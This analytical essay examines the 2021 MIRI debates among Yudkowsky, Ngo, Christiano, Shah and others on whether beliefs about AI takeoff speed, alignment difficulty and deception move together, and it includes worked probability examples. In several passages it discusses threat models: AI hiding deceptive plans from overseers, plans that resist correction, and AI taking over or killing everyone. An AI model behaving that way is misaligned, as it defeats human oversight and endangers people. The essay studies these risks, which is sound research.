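By September 2021 Ngo was telling Yudkowsky that humans had pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees mainly through culture. AI systems learn from human language from the start, so he didn't expect culture to give later systems a similar leap. He described this as a more specific version of Christiano's claim. The earlier post had moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, so he hadn't exactly changed sides. He had also suggested there that researchers group Christiano and Yudkowsky, the two main opponents of 2021, under "fast takeoff" and compare both with Hanson, who expected a much slower one.

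Shulman argued for smooth trends against Yudkowsky, yet expected an intelligence explosion within a year of human-level AI. In a comment on Ngo's write-up, he also gave a reason to expect sharp gains that Ngo had left out. Long chains of reasoning fail if any step goes wrong, so a lower error rate per step can matter enormously. For example, an AI that errs on 1% of steps will complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). If it errs on 0.1% of steps, it will succeed more than a third of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Shulman thought such effects were plausible in programming, engineering, strategy and persuasion. He was commenting on how AI might surpass people, and didn't say that this made alignment harder.

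Tallinn clearly addressed only one of the three questions, deception, where he pressed Yudkowsky to explain how an AI would get from plotting openly to hiding it. After the first session he had thanked Ngo especially, because it was great to see someone probing Yudkowsky's model so intensively. Tallinn did seem to side with Yudkowsky, since he wrote of an opposing "camp" that included Ngo and Christiano. But we can't use that to fill in his other two answers, because we would be assuming that views come bundled, which is what we are trying to find out.

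### Two ways for views to move together

Views can go together across people, so that those who expect a sudden takeoff also tend to expect alignment to be hard. They can also go together within one person, so that changing their mind about takeoff changes their mind about alignment. The first pattern doesn't imply the second, just as taller adults tend to weigh more but gaining weight doesn't make an adult taller.

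Here is how a link within one person works. Suppose someone gives a sudden takeoff a probability of 0.5. They think alignment has a 0.9 chance of being hard if takeoff is sudden, and a 0.4 chance if it is gradual. Their overall probability that alignment is hard is then

P(hard) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

Now they see evidence of steady progress and lower the probability of a sudden takeoff to 0.2, without changing anything else:

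P(hard) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

A fall of 30 percentage points in one belief has produced a fall of 15 in the other. The second fall is half the first because the two conditional probabilities differ by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. So even someone who sees a strong link, and changes their mind a lot about takeoff, may still think alignment is as likely to be hard as not.

The link also works in the other direction. If the same person had started with a 0.5 probability of a sudden takeoff and then learned that alignment is hard, they should have raised that probability to 0.45 / 0.65, or about 0.69. Their other beliefs imply this increase even if hard alignment doesn't cause a sudden takeoff.

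Two people can also look like a pessimist and an optimist even if neither sees a link between takeoff and alignment. Suppose one assigns a probability of 0.9 to a sudden takeoff and 0.9 to alignment being hard, whether or not takeoff is sudden. The other assigns 0.1 to a sudden takeoff and 0.4 to alignment being hard, again regardless of takeoff. They would fit the two-camp picture well, but evidence about takeoff alone would not change either person's view of alignment. A table of people's answers cannot distinguish this pair from a pair whose beliefs are linked.

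In a 2019 interview, Christiano was asked what he would think if AI built along current lines turned out to be nearly impossible to align. He said it would depend on how he found out. If the evidence could convince a broad group of people, he would have more hope that they would decide not to build such AI. He would come close to MIRI's pessimism only if the problem was insoluble and nobody could explain this to others any better than MIRI already could. So this discovery could change his overall estimate of the risk a little or a lot.

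He also described several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no real problem, people might cope with it as it comes up, researchers might solve it on paper beforehand, or people might refuse to build an AI that would destroy everything they value. If each had an independent, even chance of failing, all four would fail only 1 time in 16. But he thought the failures were correlated, because an incompetent civilisation is more likely both to leave the problem unsolved and to build the AI anyway, though partial success in one area could make up for weakness in another.

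This gives people a reason, unrelated to how AI works, to be pessimistic about several things at once. Ngo saw something similar in his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky expected less of governments partly because he expected a faster takeoff than Ngo did, and partly because he had a lower opinion of their competence.

We shouldn't expect anyone's beliefs to fit together as neatly as the numbers in an example, though. Christiano told AI Impacts that his views weren't "that internally coherent", and he suspected other people's were even less coherent.

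### How little anyone changed their mind

Ngo reported the largest change, a move of about 15% towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about coordination. Shulman's point about the chip supply chain, which also concerned politics, made Yudkowsky somewhat less pessimistic about controlling AI hardware. The two agreed that if aliens took ASML's staff and suppliers, the rest of the world would take more than two years to rebuild the industry but could do it within ten. That estimate may help with planning a treaty, but it doesn't bear on any of the three questions.

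Yudkowsky made one concession about takeoff. In the log of 4 October, Ngo asked him how strongly GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view over his own. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's view seemed to him close to Christiano's.

Shah's changes of mind were mostly about what other people meant. In his log with Yudkowsky, he began by treating MIRI's idea of corrigibility and Christiano's as separate concepts, but came to think that everyone had meant much the same thing. He barely changed his view of how hard alignment is. When Yudkowsky offered to make up some "weird false specifics" about how an AI might acquire a bad goal, Shah said they probably wouldn't change his mind much.

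Yudkowsky thought that other people should already have become more pessimistic. He argued that if you can predict that experience will make you more pessimistic, you should become more pessimistic now. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail. They did not end up betting, because the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone.

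Nobody reported revising two of the three answers during the talks, so we have no example of answers changing together. Ngo's 15% is mild evidence against the answers being tightly bundled, since it involved little change in his views on how AI thinks.

Ngo had earlier come closest to changing his views on takeoff and alignment together. He wrote that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position "before the GPTs". By 2021 he saw a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He had also told Yudkowsky that GPT-3 was a reason for optimism about alignment, so these models seem to have led him to expect both more gradual progress and easier alignment. But the models were evidence on both questions, so he may have drawn the two conclusions separately, rather than changing his mind about alignment *because* he had changed it about takeoff. He also admitted that his theory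 deserved less credit for fitting evidence he had already seen.

### A small and selected group

With so few people, even a perfect correlation between their answers would prove little. Eight of the participants were Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger from MIRI, plus Ngo, Shah, Christiano, Cotra and Shulman. In a hypothetical split that goes beyond what they said, the three from MIRI would expect both a sudden takeoff and hard alignment, and the other five would expect neither. How surprising would this split be if the two questions were unrelated?

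There are (8 × 7 × 6) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56 ways to pick three people out of eight. If three people expect a sudden takeoff and three expect hard alignment, they would be the same three by chance only 1 time in 56, or a bit under 2%, so a perfect match looks like good evidence that the two views come bundled.

But this calculation assumes that all eight made up their minds independently. The three from MIRI work together. If we count them as one opinion, we have six opinions, one of which is worried on each question, and the chance of a match rises to 1 in 6. Christiano, Cotra and Shulman had also discussed these subjects with one another for years. If we count them as one opinion too, we have four, and the chance rises to 1 in 4.

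The actual answers are patchier than this. Four people addressed all three questions, and if we again count doubt as a no, Yudkowsky differs from the other three each time. If one person in four differs on each question, it will by chance be the same person on two questions 1 time in 4, and on all three 1 time in 16. I would not give this pattern much weight, particularly since Ngo's and Shah's places in it depend on how we treat "I'm not sure".

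The choice of participants makes the problem worse. MIRI set up the chat server to work through its disagreements with Ngo, Open Philanthropy and others, so it had reason to invite people who were less worried than its own staff. That selection alone can create a bundle. Imagine a field of eight outsiders, one for each possible combination of answers to the three questions. Four of them expect a sudden takeoff. Two of those four expect alignment to be hard, and so do two of the other four, so the two views are unrelated in this field.

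Now suppose that three MIRI researchers, who are worried on all three questions, invite only the outsiders who are worried on at most one. Four outsiders qualify, so the group has seven people. Four of them expect a sudden takeoff (the three MIRI researchers and one guest), and three of those four (75%) also expect hard alignment. Of the three who expect a gradual takeoff, only one (33%) expects hard alignment. Choosing guests this way has produced a clear pattern between views that were unrelated.

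Among the four guests alone, the pattern is reversed. The one who expects a sudden takeoff doesn't expect alignment to be hard, because MIRI would not have invited anyone worried about both. MIRI would also have had little reason to invite people who expect gradual progress but think alignment will be very hard and AI will be deceptive, since the debate was about why others were less worried. Those people are the clearest counterexamples to the two-camp picture.

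## Did the participants trace their disagreement to one source or to several?

A commenter on Ngo and Yudkowsky's 14 September log summarized it as a disagreement about how hard alignment is, which led the two to discuss what might underlie that disagreement. The participants suggested at least half a dozen possible sources between them. If one of these is a root crux, changing a person's mind about it should change their views on takeoff, alignment and deception together, whichever side they are on. A belief that would change Ngo's views but not Yudkowsky's explains only part of their disagreement.

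### Yudkowsky's objection to "main points"

Yudkowsky made the source of the disagreement harder to find, because he objected when people told him what his view rested on. In the note that opens his first log with Ngo, he explained that his arguments depend on where the other person gets stuck. He had once argued that superintelligence was possible, that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that AIs with different goals would still want many of the same things. By 2021, most people close to Open Philanthropy were stuck on other points, so he talked about those. He asked readers to write "Eliezer replied that", which reports what they saw, instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", which guesses at what was in his mind. He also warned them not to treat this distinction as his one big reason for asking.

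Ngo had met the same objection on 10 September. His summary described imagining advanced AI as an "outcome pump" as a "particularly helpful" thought experiment. An outcome pump picks out futures where a certain outcome occurred and takes whatever action leads to them. Yudkowsky changed "particularly helpful" to "attempted explanatory", since he didn't think most readers had understood the idea. In their comments on the summary, he suggested two reasons why people kept exaggerating the importance of whatever he had just mentioned. One was that it makes MIRI look like eccentrics obsessed with an odd concept. The other was that it lets listeners believe he overrates the concept, when they may be the ones stuck on a minor point that he has to stop and explain.

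Ngo had a simpler explanation. Yudkowsky had said that a time-travel story finally made optimisation click for him, and Ngo thought the outcome pump was similar but easier to convey. Consequentialism had also kept coming up in their first session. Ngo's inference was reasonable, but Yudkowsky's correction matters when reading the logs. The two men spent hours on consequentialism because they disagreed about it, which doesn't by itself make it the source of their other disagreements.

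Shah tried to settle by email how central the argument was to Yudkowsky's view. He had begun a draft summary with "His main argument", and Yudkowsky asked him to change it. Shah asked whether it was one of several fairly independent arguments, so that losing it would hardly affect Yudkowsky's conclusion; his main argument, with emphases chosen for Ngo; or something he rarely thought about that had somehow become the topic. Shah said he would write "His argument in this particular dialogue" if Yudkowsky couldn't choose, and the published summary uses almost those words.

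### Could AI be useful enough before it is dangerous?

Soares made the most direct attempt to name a source. In his notes of 12 September, he wrote that the question of whether to expect a phase shift, after which AI makes deep plans, was "close to the heart of the disagreement". He suspected that others, perhaps including Ngo, thought the phase shift was unlikely and saw him as preparing for a strange and unlucky case. He drafted a statement of this position for Ngo to endorse, though he doubted Ngo would accept the wording.

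Two days later, Soares said a key crux was whether "non-scary cognition" could end the danger. He suggested an alternative crux, whether people would have a fairly long time to study such AI before the scary kind arrived. That time might give researchers enough practice to align later systems, even if the weaker AI couldn't prevent disaster itself. Soares guessed that much of Ngo's hope lay in a "half-capable" period between the two kinds of AI, and that Yudkowsky was confident humanity wouldn't pass through it slowly.

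Yudkowsky had already told Ngo that many people are optimistic because they suppose less dangerous uses of AI can save the world, and he called this a big crux of his own. He also named a more specific crux, saying that if designing nanomachines took only the kinds of thinking that protein folding takes, people might safely do it with a successor to AlphaFold. He didn't believe that it did, but said it would change his mind if true, though perhaps no one else's.

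Yudkowsky gave Ngo another example of a task he thought would need dangerous AI. The AI must build a system that makes two strawberries, identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level, and puts them on a plate. He thought the hard part was something like inventing a whole field of engineering without being able to run lots of detailed simulations using little compute. Ngo found this a "pretty reasonable bar".

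Ngo put the question more precisely in January 2022, in comments on a post by Raemon (2022), *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* The post argued that most plans likely to cure cancer would involve consequentialism and acquiring resources. Ngo replaced curing cancer with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to suppose that it works for the galaxy. He wanted to know whether it works for the tasks in between, such as founding a billion-dollar company or solving alignment.

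Ngo asked, for each task, how agentic the first AI able to do it would be. By agency he roughly meant how much better an AI is at taking over the world than at other kinds of work, relative to humans. He hoped that the first AI able to do some pivotal task would not be very agentic. Other commenters pointed out that a highly agentic AI might do terrible things if someone asked it to cure cancer. Ngo thought this was little evidence either way, because such an AI would do terrible things given almost any task.

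One commenter, DaemonicSigil, thought the danger depended on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo asked why the danger shouldn't begin with tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knew the exact threshold.

Soares added a reason to expect danger somewhere in the middle. A plan for a long research project has to cover every possible experimental result, so nobody can write it all down beforehand. Even if each experiment has only two possible results, twenty experiments have 2^20 possible sequences of results, or about a million. In practice, the plan has to include something that keeps reasoning as results come in. This makes it harder to believe in an AI that cures cancer by writing out a fixed list of instructions, but it doesn't show how agentic the reasoner must be.

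Christiano reached a similar conclusion while arguing about takeoff. Yudkowsky told him that the AI that ends the world might be the first to acquire "the real core of generality", or the first whose improvements multiply. In the log of their discussion, Christiano called this the "real disagreement" and said he thought the models behind it were "bonkers". Later that month, when Cotra asked whether the time an AI needs to foom would fall suddenly from infinity to something small, he again said this was probably the important disagreement.

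In the Alignment Newsletter (2022), Shah complained that the Ngo debate hadn't spent enough time on whether non-scary AI could do better alignment research. He called this question "a major crux", and repeated that he expected a more gradual change in how AI thinks than Yudkowsky did.

People who started from different questions kept reaching roughly the same disagreement, as we would expect if it underlay the others. Someone who expects a sharp change from shallow to deep thinking has reason to expect a jump in ability, to doubt that methods tested before the change will work after it, and to expect the AI to become able to plan around its overseers at about the same time. Of all the sources of disagreement the participants named, whether to expect this change comes closest to explaining all three answers.

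This explanation has a weakness, however. "There will be no long period of useful but harmless AI" is a claim about takeoff and alignment combined, so a person could believe it because of their views on those questions. Also, Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual progress was about investment, and that reason doesn't depend on whether AI thinks in shallow patterns or deep plans. He and Yudkowsky could agree about how AI thinks and still disagree about how quickly companies would find the next improvement.

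### One view of intelligence, or the same mistake twice?

Ngo thought he saw a connection between Yudkowsky's old arguments about takeoff and his newer ones about alignment. On 8 September, he said that Yudkowsky seemed to have been trying for years to share two core intuitions, one about a type of recursive self-improvement and the other about a type of consequentialism. Yudkowsky answered that he had only "one view of intelligence", and that what he argued about depended on where people had been "weirdly obstinate".

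In 2008, Yudkowsky argued about what happens above the human level because Hanson resisted his claims about how AI's abilities scale. Later, people couldn't see why alignment is hard and got stuck on consequentialism, so he argued about that. He said that a theory of why he talked about both would be a theory of why other people got stuck on both, and that it would mostly be "overexplaining an accident". He said he would have ended up explaining different things if Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing the dangers of AI, had been running the effective altruism movement.

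Ngo thought the two sets of claims were wrong in a similar way, because they "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky replied that this might be how it feels not to understand an abstraction. He said Hanson had kept asking him why he trusted his abstractions so much, while Hanson trusted worse ones. Soares thought Ngo's comment probably contained "some juicy part of the disagreement" and proposed starting the next session with it.

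When they resumed on 14 September, Ngo said that even powerful abstractions become messy when applied to the real world. AI had made great progress without improving itself, he said, and Yudkowsky's early writing had paid too little attention to that possibility. Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed this, but he thought he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. His claims about self-improving AI could still be true, even though researchers had first got results by running a huge number of chips. He compared himself to someone who worries about how an app will cope with a million users, when the company will fail because it can't hire enough programmers to build it.

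Ngo thought this distinction was mostly semantic. He pointed out that a forecast also assumes that nothing else will come along and make the abstraction much less relevant. This assumption had failed for self-improvement, and Yudkowsky's argument that consequentialism leads to extinction depends on a similar one. Ngo argued that if someone had told them in 2008 that AI was about to go through a surprising revolution, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the right thing to focus on, even without knowing what the revolution would be.

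Suppose someone is 95% sure that an argument is right about the kind of AI it describes, but only 60% sure of the extra premise that this kind of AI will decide what happens. They should give the resulting forecast a probability of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Even complete certainty about the argument would raise this only to 0.60.

Yudkowsky agreed that the premise was necessary and that people should state such premises explicitly, but he thought his earlier remarks about miracles already covered the possibility of a surprise. He said another revolution in AI was quite possible, but expecting one to bring a particular benefit was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. When Ngo asked whether he put the chance of a miracle saving us above or below 10%, Yudkowsky said below, largely because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one.

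Ngo had thought "miracle" meant an event with a negligible chance. He now said he was much less confident about how far he and Yudkowsky disagreed, at least about how AI thinks. Yudkowsky suggested that something possible under Ngo's model was impossible under his own. Ngo partly agreed, but said he was thinking of a broad range of ways Yudkowsky could be wrong about consequentialism.

Yudkowsky also denied that consequentialism and self-improvement were closely related. He called them "very different notions" and said consequentialism was much simpler. He saw little connection between them except that both belonged to "a coherent worldview about cognition". He added that he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond human level, not how it would reach that level.

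These replies partly support the idea of a single root. Yudkowsky said he drew his claims about takeoff and alignment from the same understanding of intelligence, so persuading him that this understanding was badly wrong would presumably weaken both. But a worldview is too broad to be a useful crux, since it may contain dozens of beliefs that he could give up one at a time. He had already admitted that AI had come further without self-improvement than he expected, yet he remained as pessimistic about alignment as before.

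Yudkowsky's remark about an accident suggests that Hanson and Ngo could have had unrelated reasons for doubting his beliefs, even if he held them for a single reason. Hanson disagreed with him about how AI's abilities scale, and Ngo about how soon a capable AI would have to be a dangerous planner.

### What counts as evidence?

Soares found a possible "meta-crux" in a dispute about predictions. Yudkowsky often appealed to expected utility, which scores a plan by multiplying the value, U, of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

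EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

For example, a plan with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of 5, so it beats a plan certain to produce an outcome worth 4. Yudkowsky didn't think minds have to do this arithmetic explicitly, but he expected an AI that could solve many new problems to act roughly as if it did when dividing limited resources between conflicting plans.

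Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some events likelier than others, and act accordingly. When Ngo found this prediction too easy, Yudkowsky compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He argued that this prediction depends on evolution, even if a sceptic may call it common sense, because without evolution animals could just as well enjoy things associated with rolling down hills.

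Ngo replied that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. He thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans. He said we can either reason from those as carefully as possible or claim to be humble while relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought having so few examples made the lack of successful predictions more worrying.

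They also couldn't agree on what would count as a prediction. Yudkowsky asked for an example from probability theory, and Ngo suggested applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every useful algorithm that employs expected utility as a prediction, which seemed too easy to him.

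They continued the argument in public comments, which Bensinger quoted in the log by Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating probability theory like Newton's theory of gravity, which astronomers used to predict the existence of Neptune. He thought Ngo should ask how we know that real AI will end up close to the abstraction, just as people would ask Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his calculations assumed. Nobody would ask Newton to prove that calculus was powerful by producing something valuable with it.

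Ngo said he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. Since he didn't have it in his head as Yudkowsky did, being told that it predicted something put him in much the same position as if the investor George Soros had said that his theory of "reflexivity" predicted it. A full explanation would be best, but Yudkowsky had found that hard to give, so Ngo had asked for impressive predictions instead, to help him tell precise abstractions from "evocative metaphors".

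Ngo has the stronger argument in this exchange. Yudkowsky is right that a mathematical tool doesn't have to predict a planet, but his forecast that training will produce dangerous planners is a claim about the world. He most needed to answer his own question of how we know that real AI will be close to the abstraction, and two examples produced by evolution leave a lot of doubt.

Soares thought Yudkowsky's probabilities might be concentrated and Ngo's spread out because they had different standards of evidence. This difference could affect their views on takeoff, alignment and deception, because someone who trusts a theory after seeing few examples will tend to be confident about whatever it implies. But it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky expects disaster in particular, since someone equally willing to trust a theory could be just as sure that alignment is easy.

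The same issue came up in the takeoff debate. Christiano said he didn't mind if his crux with Yudkowsky led to no observable differences, but that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't take credit for the predictions of his own worldview. Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had asked what advance predictions the theories in Christiano's essay had made. He thought people raised this kind of objection very selectively. His complaint was fair, since Ngo had called Christiano's arguments strong without mentioning any such predictions.

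### Abstraction and modesty

On 6 November, Yudkowsky argued to Shah that other people were optimistic because they described AI so abstractly that its properties could change from one moment to the next. Someone who proposes an AI that "just helps humans" might imagine it handing over complete instructions for building nanomachines when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Yudkowsky said MIRI was the only group that gave concrete examples, and also by far the most pessimistic. He had made a similar complaint about Christiano's essay, so he was offering one explanation for optimism about both takeoff and alignment.

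If he were right, optimists would become more pessimistic once they described their ideas in detail. Shah then described a specific way of training an AI on rated emails and tweets, and remained about as optimistic as before. Christiano named specific industries when Yudkowsky asked where AI could improve the economy, and didn't change his forecast. Yudkowsky himself had asked for more discussion of specific ideas on 14 September, and was surprised afterwards at how badly he had kept to this. He proposed that Soares point it out next time. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was the one relying too heavily on abstractions.

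Yudkowsky also attributed the disagreement to excessive modesty. He thought Christiano's essay belonged to a "Modesty worldview", in which nobody can know about a promising path to AGI that the rest of the industry has missed. He told Ngo that he expected more success in talking people out of specific errors than out of "the infinite pit of humble ignorance". Ngo said he was strongly against humble ignorance too, though less so than Yudkowsky, and later complained that Yudkowsky still thought he was more modest than he was.

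These diagnoses could in principle explain any disagreement, but a crux has to be something the person recognises as a reason for their own view. Ngo didn't recognise himself in the description and asked Yudkowsky to assume he was "at least making a more interesting error than that".

### Politics and takeoff

Ngo suggested on 8 September that disagreements about geopolitics were probably also driving the debate. He still preferred to discuss how AI thinks, partly because political claims seemed more sensitive to make in public. Yudkowsky later agreed that politics might lie "upstream of more technical disagreements", because governments' behavior affects what an AI would have to do to prevent disaster.

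When they finally discussed politics, Yudkowsky said the most anyone could hope for was cooperation like that between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war. The two countries had installed a direct line between their leaders, and he doubted that today's governments could manage even that. He thought it most likely that governments wouldn't react to AGI in advance at all, just as they hadn't prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007. If they did react, he expected them to do the wrong thing in some unpredictable way, as the American drug regulator, the FDA, did when it banned hospitals from using their own COVID tests.

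Ngo said the pandemic could equally show that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid a small risk. Yudkowsky found this absurdly optimistic. Ngo replied that it wasn't his main prediction and that he was showing how Yudkowsky's view seemed to rely on pessimistic interpretations. He asked what could have led them to foresee the severe lockdowns that many countries imposed, and Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't foreseen them.

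Politics can't be the root of Yudkowsky's pessimism. Ngo asked him to suppose that only two centralised actors could ever build AGI. Yudkowsky said the world would be "VASTLY safer" but would still have less than a 50% chance of survival. Politics might affect how soon AI changes the economy and how much time researchers have, but it has little effect on whether training produces an AI that hides its goals.

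Soares noticed that part of the political disagreement was about takeoff. He suspected that Ngo pictured governments facing AGI after a century's worth of progress in ten years, when people were much richer and had seen a couple of warning shots. Yudkowsky pictured them facing it "the day after tomorrow". Two people who agreed about how competent today's governments are could still make different forecasts if they had these different situations in mind.

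At the end of that session, Ngo said that the crux had come to depend, "to a surprising extent", on takeoff speeds, so he asked Yudkowsky for a longer response to Christiano's essay. The long debate with Christiano therefore started as an attempt to resolve a disagreement about alignment.

Takeoff wasn't a crux for Yudkowsky in the same way. In his commentary, he imagined a group using a language model to persuade voters to open their borders and allow more housing, which doubled the world economy over four years before real AGI arrived. That would satisfy Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but Yudkowsky's response was "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." The next day, he considered a world where many competitors reach AGI through lots of little innovations, and still thought everybody would die. Earlier in the commentary, he had complained that people treat any one scenario he sketches as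 the "lynchpin" of his worldview.

Shah's reaction also suggests the link was weak for some people. On 21 September, he read Yudkowsky's argument that regulation would stop early AI from having much effect on the economy. It made him expect somewhat less deployment of AI before dangerous AI arrived, but he wasn't sure how much it changed his estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Shah's summary and Bensinger's list

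Shah argued most clearly for several sources. In the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he suspected his greater optimism came from three main disagreements with Yudkowsky, about partial safety measures, the goals AI will end up with, and coordination. He thought his hope for partial measures depended on what non-scary AI can do, but he didn't say this about the other two disagreements. Even if Yudkowsky convinced him that only dangerous AI can do useful alignment research, Shah could still hope that the dangerous AI would have a good goal. This counts against treating the question of what non-scary AI can do as the root of the whole disagreement, at least for Shah.

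He had less success finding a source for the takeoff dispute. He thought Christiano and Yudkowsky had mostly talked past each other, so he listed five ideas behind the discontinuous view and four behind the continuous one. He believed all nine to some degree and suspected that neither man would strongly reject any of them.

One of the nine claims is that a steady increase can have a sudden effect. Shah's examples were a growing lump of fissile material and an AI that can hide only 95% of its deceptive acts, and so does nothing deceptive until it can hide them all. Another claim is that early coding assistants will be bad and will then improve fairly smoothly. A person can believe both. Shah concluded that Christiano and Yudkowsky must disagree about other claims that nobody had yet made explicit.

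When the series ended, MIRI opened a public discussion in which Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah were willing to answer questions. Bensinger posted a list there of important questions on which people in the field seemed to disagree a lot. The blog post *What is AI alignment about?* (2022) includes a copy. The list has sixteen entries under five headings, with nine entries about the path to AGI. Among other things, Bensinger asked whether AGI will be a larger version of systems like GPT-3, and whether a new approach would produce AGI while only a few people were trying the approach or after large companies had adopted it. He also asked whether the difficulty of alignment is like that of building a secure operating system that works on the first try, or like that of the engineering and logistics of the Manhattan Project.

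One belief could affect the answers to all sixteen questions on Bensinger's list, so the disagreements could have a single source. But Bensinger, who edited the whole series, didn't single out any question as the one the others depend on. The continuity of progress appears only as part of an entry about when AGI will arrive. Deception has no entry, and the closest is a question about whether to expect warning shots.

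## Does a sudden takeoff make alignment harder or deception likelier?

Ngo asked for a debate about takeoff because his disagreement with Yudkowsky about alignment had come to depend on it, but Yudkowsky thought everyone would die whether takeoff was fast or slow. Which of them had the better view of takeoff's importance depends on how much a belief about takeoff speed supports a belief about alignment, regardless of who holds it.

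One belief entails another if the first can't be true while the second is false, so a single coherent counterexample disproves an entailment. A probabilistic tie is weaker, because learning that the first belief is true should make you more confident of the second but not certain of it.

### From sudden progress to hard alignment

A short takeoff gives people less time to find out what is wrong with an AI and fix it. Suppose each round of building, testing and repairing takes six months and has a 20% chance of producing a method that would work on a superintelligence. In five years, researchers get ten rounds and an 89% chance of success (1 − 0.8^10). In one year, they get two rounds and a 36% chance. If each round has only a 1% chance of success, the figures are about 10% and 2%. Someone who already thinks alignment is extremely hard will therefore expect failure at either speed, and evidence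 about takeoff will hardly change their estimate. This may partly explain why the slow takeoffs Yudkowsky imagined did so little to make him more hopeful.

The number of rounds depends on how long takeoff lasts, and takeoff can be short without any jump. Suppose superintelligence takes three times as much computing to train as the first AI that transforms the economy, and developers triple their computing every year. AI's abilities could improve smoothly, and researchers would still have only a year between the two.

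A big jump in AI abilities could break many safety methods at once, and nobody would have practised on anything like the new system. If abilities rise gradually, safety methods will probably fail one or two at a time, and people can replace each one while the others still work.

But a method that works at every level of ability would still work after a jump. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett sketches a way to get one. He argues that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to tell whether an AI slightly smarter than they are is behaving badly, and adjust its rewards. That AI could then help them align a smarter one, and so on, perhaps without limit. But each step is small, so a large jump would break the sequence even if Barnett is right about judging and producing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a more robust method,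 one that would make an AI report what it knows even in the worst case. If someone found such a method, it would matter much less how quickly AI had improved.

A sudden takeoff might make precautions easier to take. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander points out that whoever has the first transformative AI would then control the whole process, and could take every precaution without having to lobby a government. He suggests that the slower you expect takeoff to be, the less you should work on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on being able to steer governments and companies.

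A sudden takeoff is probabilistically linked to alignment being hard, but doesn't entail it. The link is strongest for people who think alignment is difficult but not close to hopeless.

### Christiano and Soares on self-improvement

Christiano suspected that MIRI's case against ordinary alignment work relied on a fast takeoff. He said so in a comment on *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a June 2022 post by Soares and Bensinger. The post answered people who, like Ngo, thought Yudkowsky had spent too much time on the idea of AI improving itself. Soares and Bensinger defended the idea much as Yudkowsky had to Ngo, as an argument that AI could get far beyond humans, but said that self-improvement didn't have to come before the catastrophe. If the first AGI had a messy enough mind, it might invent nanotechnology that killed everyone before it understood itself well enough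 to improve itself. They added that a self-improving system would probably be even harder to align.

Christiano replied that this kind of takeoff kept coming up when Soares and Yudkowsky explained why aligning AI built with present-day methods wouldn't help. Sometimes they mentioned it openly, but often it seemed to be a strong background assumption. He guessed that it accounted for about a quarter of their total disagreement. He said it was strange for Soares to dismiss work on such systems if Soares thought there was a 50% chance that ordinary training would still be driving progress at the crucial time.

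Christiano saw improving AI as one of many jobs people do, and expected AI to overtake them at it around the same time as at the others. He guessed, with numbers he admitted were made up, that AI would already be superhuman at 15–60% of tasks when it became superhuman at AI research. He expected that by the time AI was doubling the pace of that research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, and more likely about $1 trillion. People would then have to align both the AIs doing the research and the new AIs it produced. He asked why that would be so different from aligning existing systems.

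Soares agreed that he didn't expect this "normal, boring" world, but said self-improvement wasn't his reason. He said natural selection had pushed humans past some threshold that chimpanzees never reached. Humans had then gained many new abilities through a process that was neither natural selection nor self-improvement, and he expected that similar shocks could happen again. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds in the past, and he apologised.

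Christiano then asked whether anything in existing machine learning looked like a threshold, or whether the argument rested only on the example of chimpanzees and humans. Another commenter answered that scientific ideas often come together all at once. The commenter added that an AI that can do one science may be able to do the rest, as humans can, and so pass many thresholds together.

Soares's answer drops self-improvement from the argument but keeps an abrupt change in ability. Christiano seems to have been wrong about the mechanism but right that an assumption of sudden change supported the case against present-day methods. Soares also argued that a strong plan resists correction, and that argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI learns to make strong plans. But if nothing like the human threshold lies ahead, he has much less reason to think that lessons from current systems will stop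 applying. His view of takeoff is therefore one of the reasons for his conclusion about alignment.

### Does gradual progress give people more than one try?

The dispute reached a wider public in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which says that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, argued in her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), that this rests on an unstated claim that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for us to learn anything by studying them. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she wrote, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". After reading an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky had told her that he didn't believe his arguments depended on a fast takeoff. She disagreed, and complained that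 he and Soares had barely tried to explain why they expected one.

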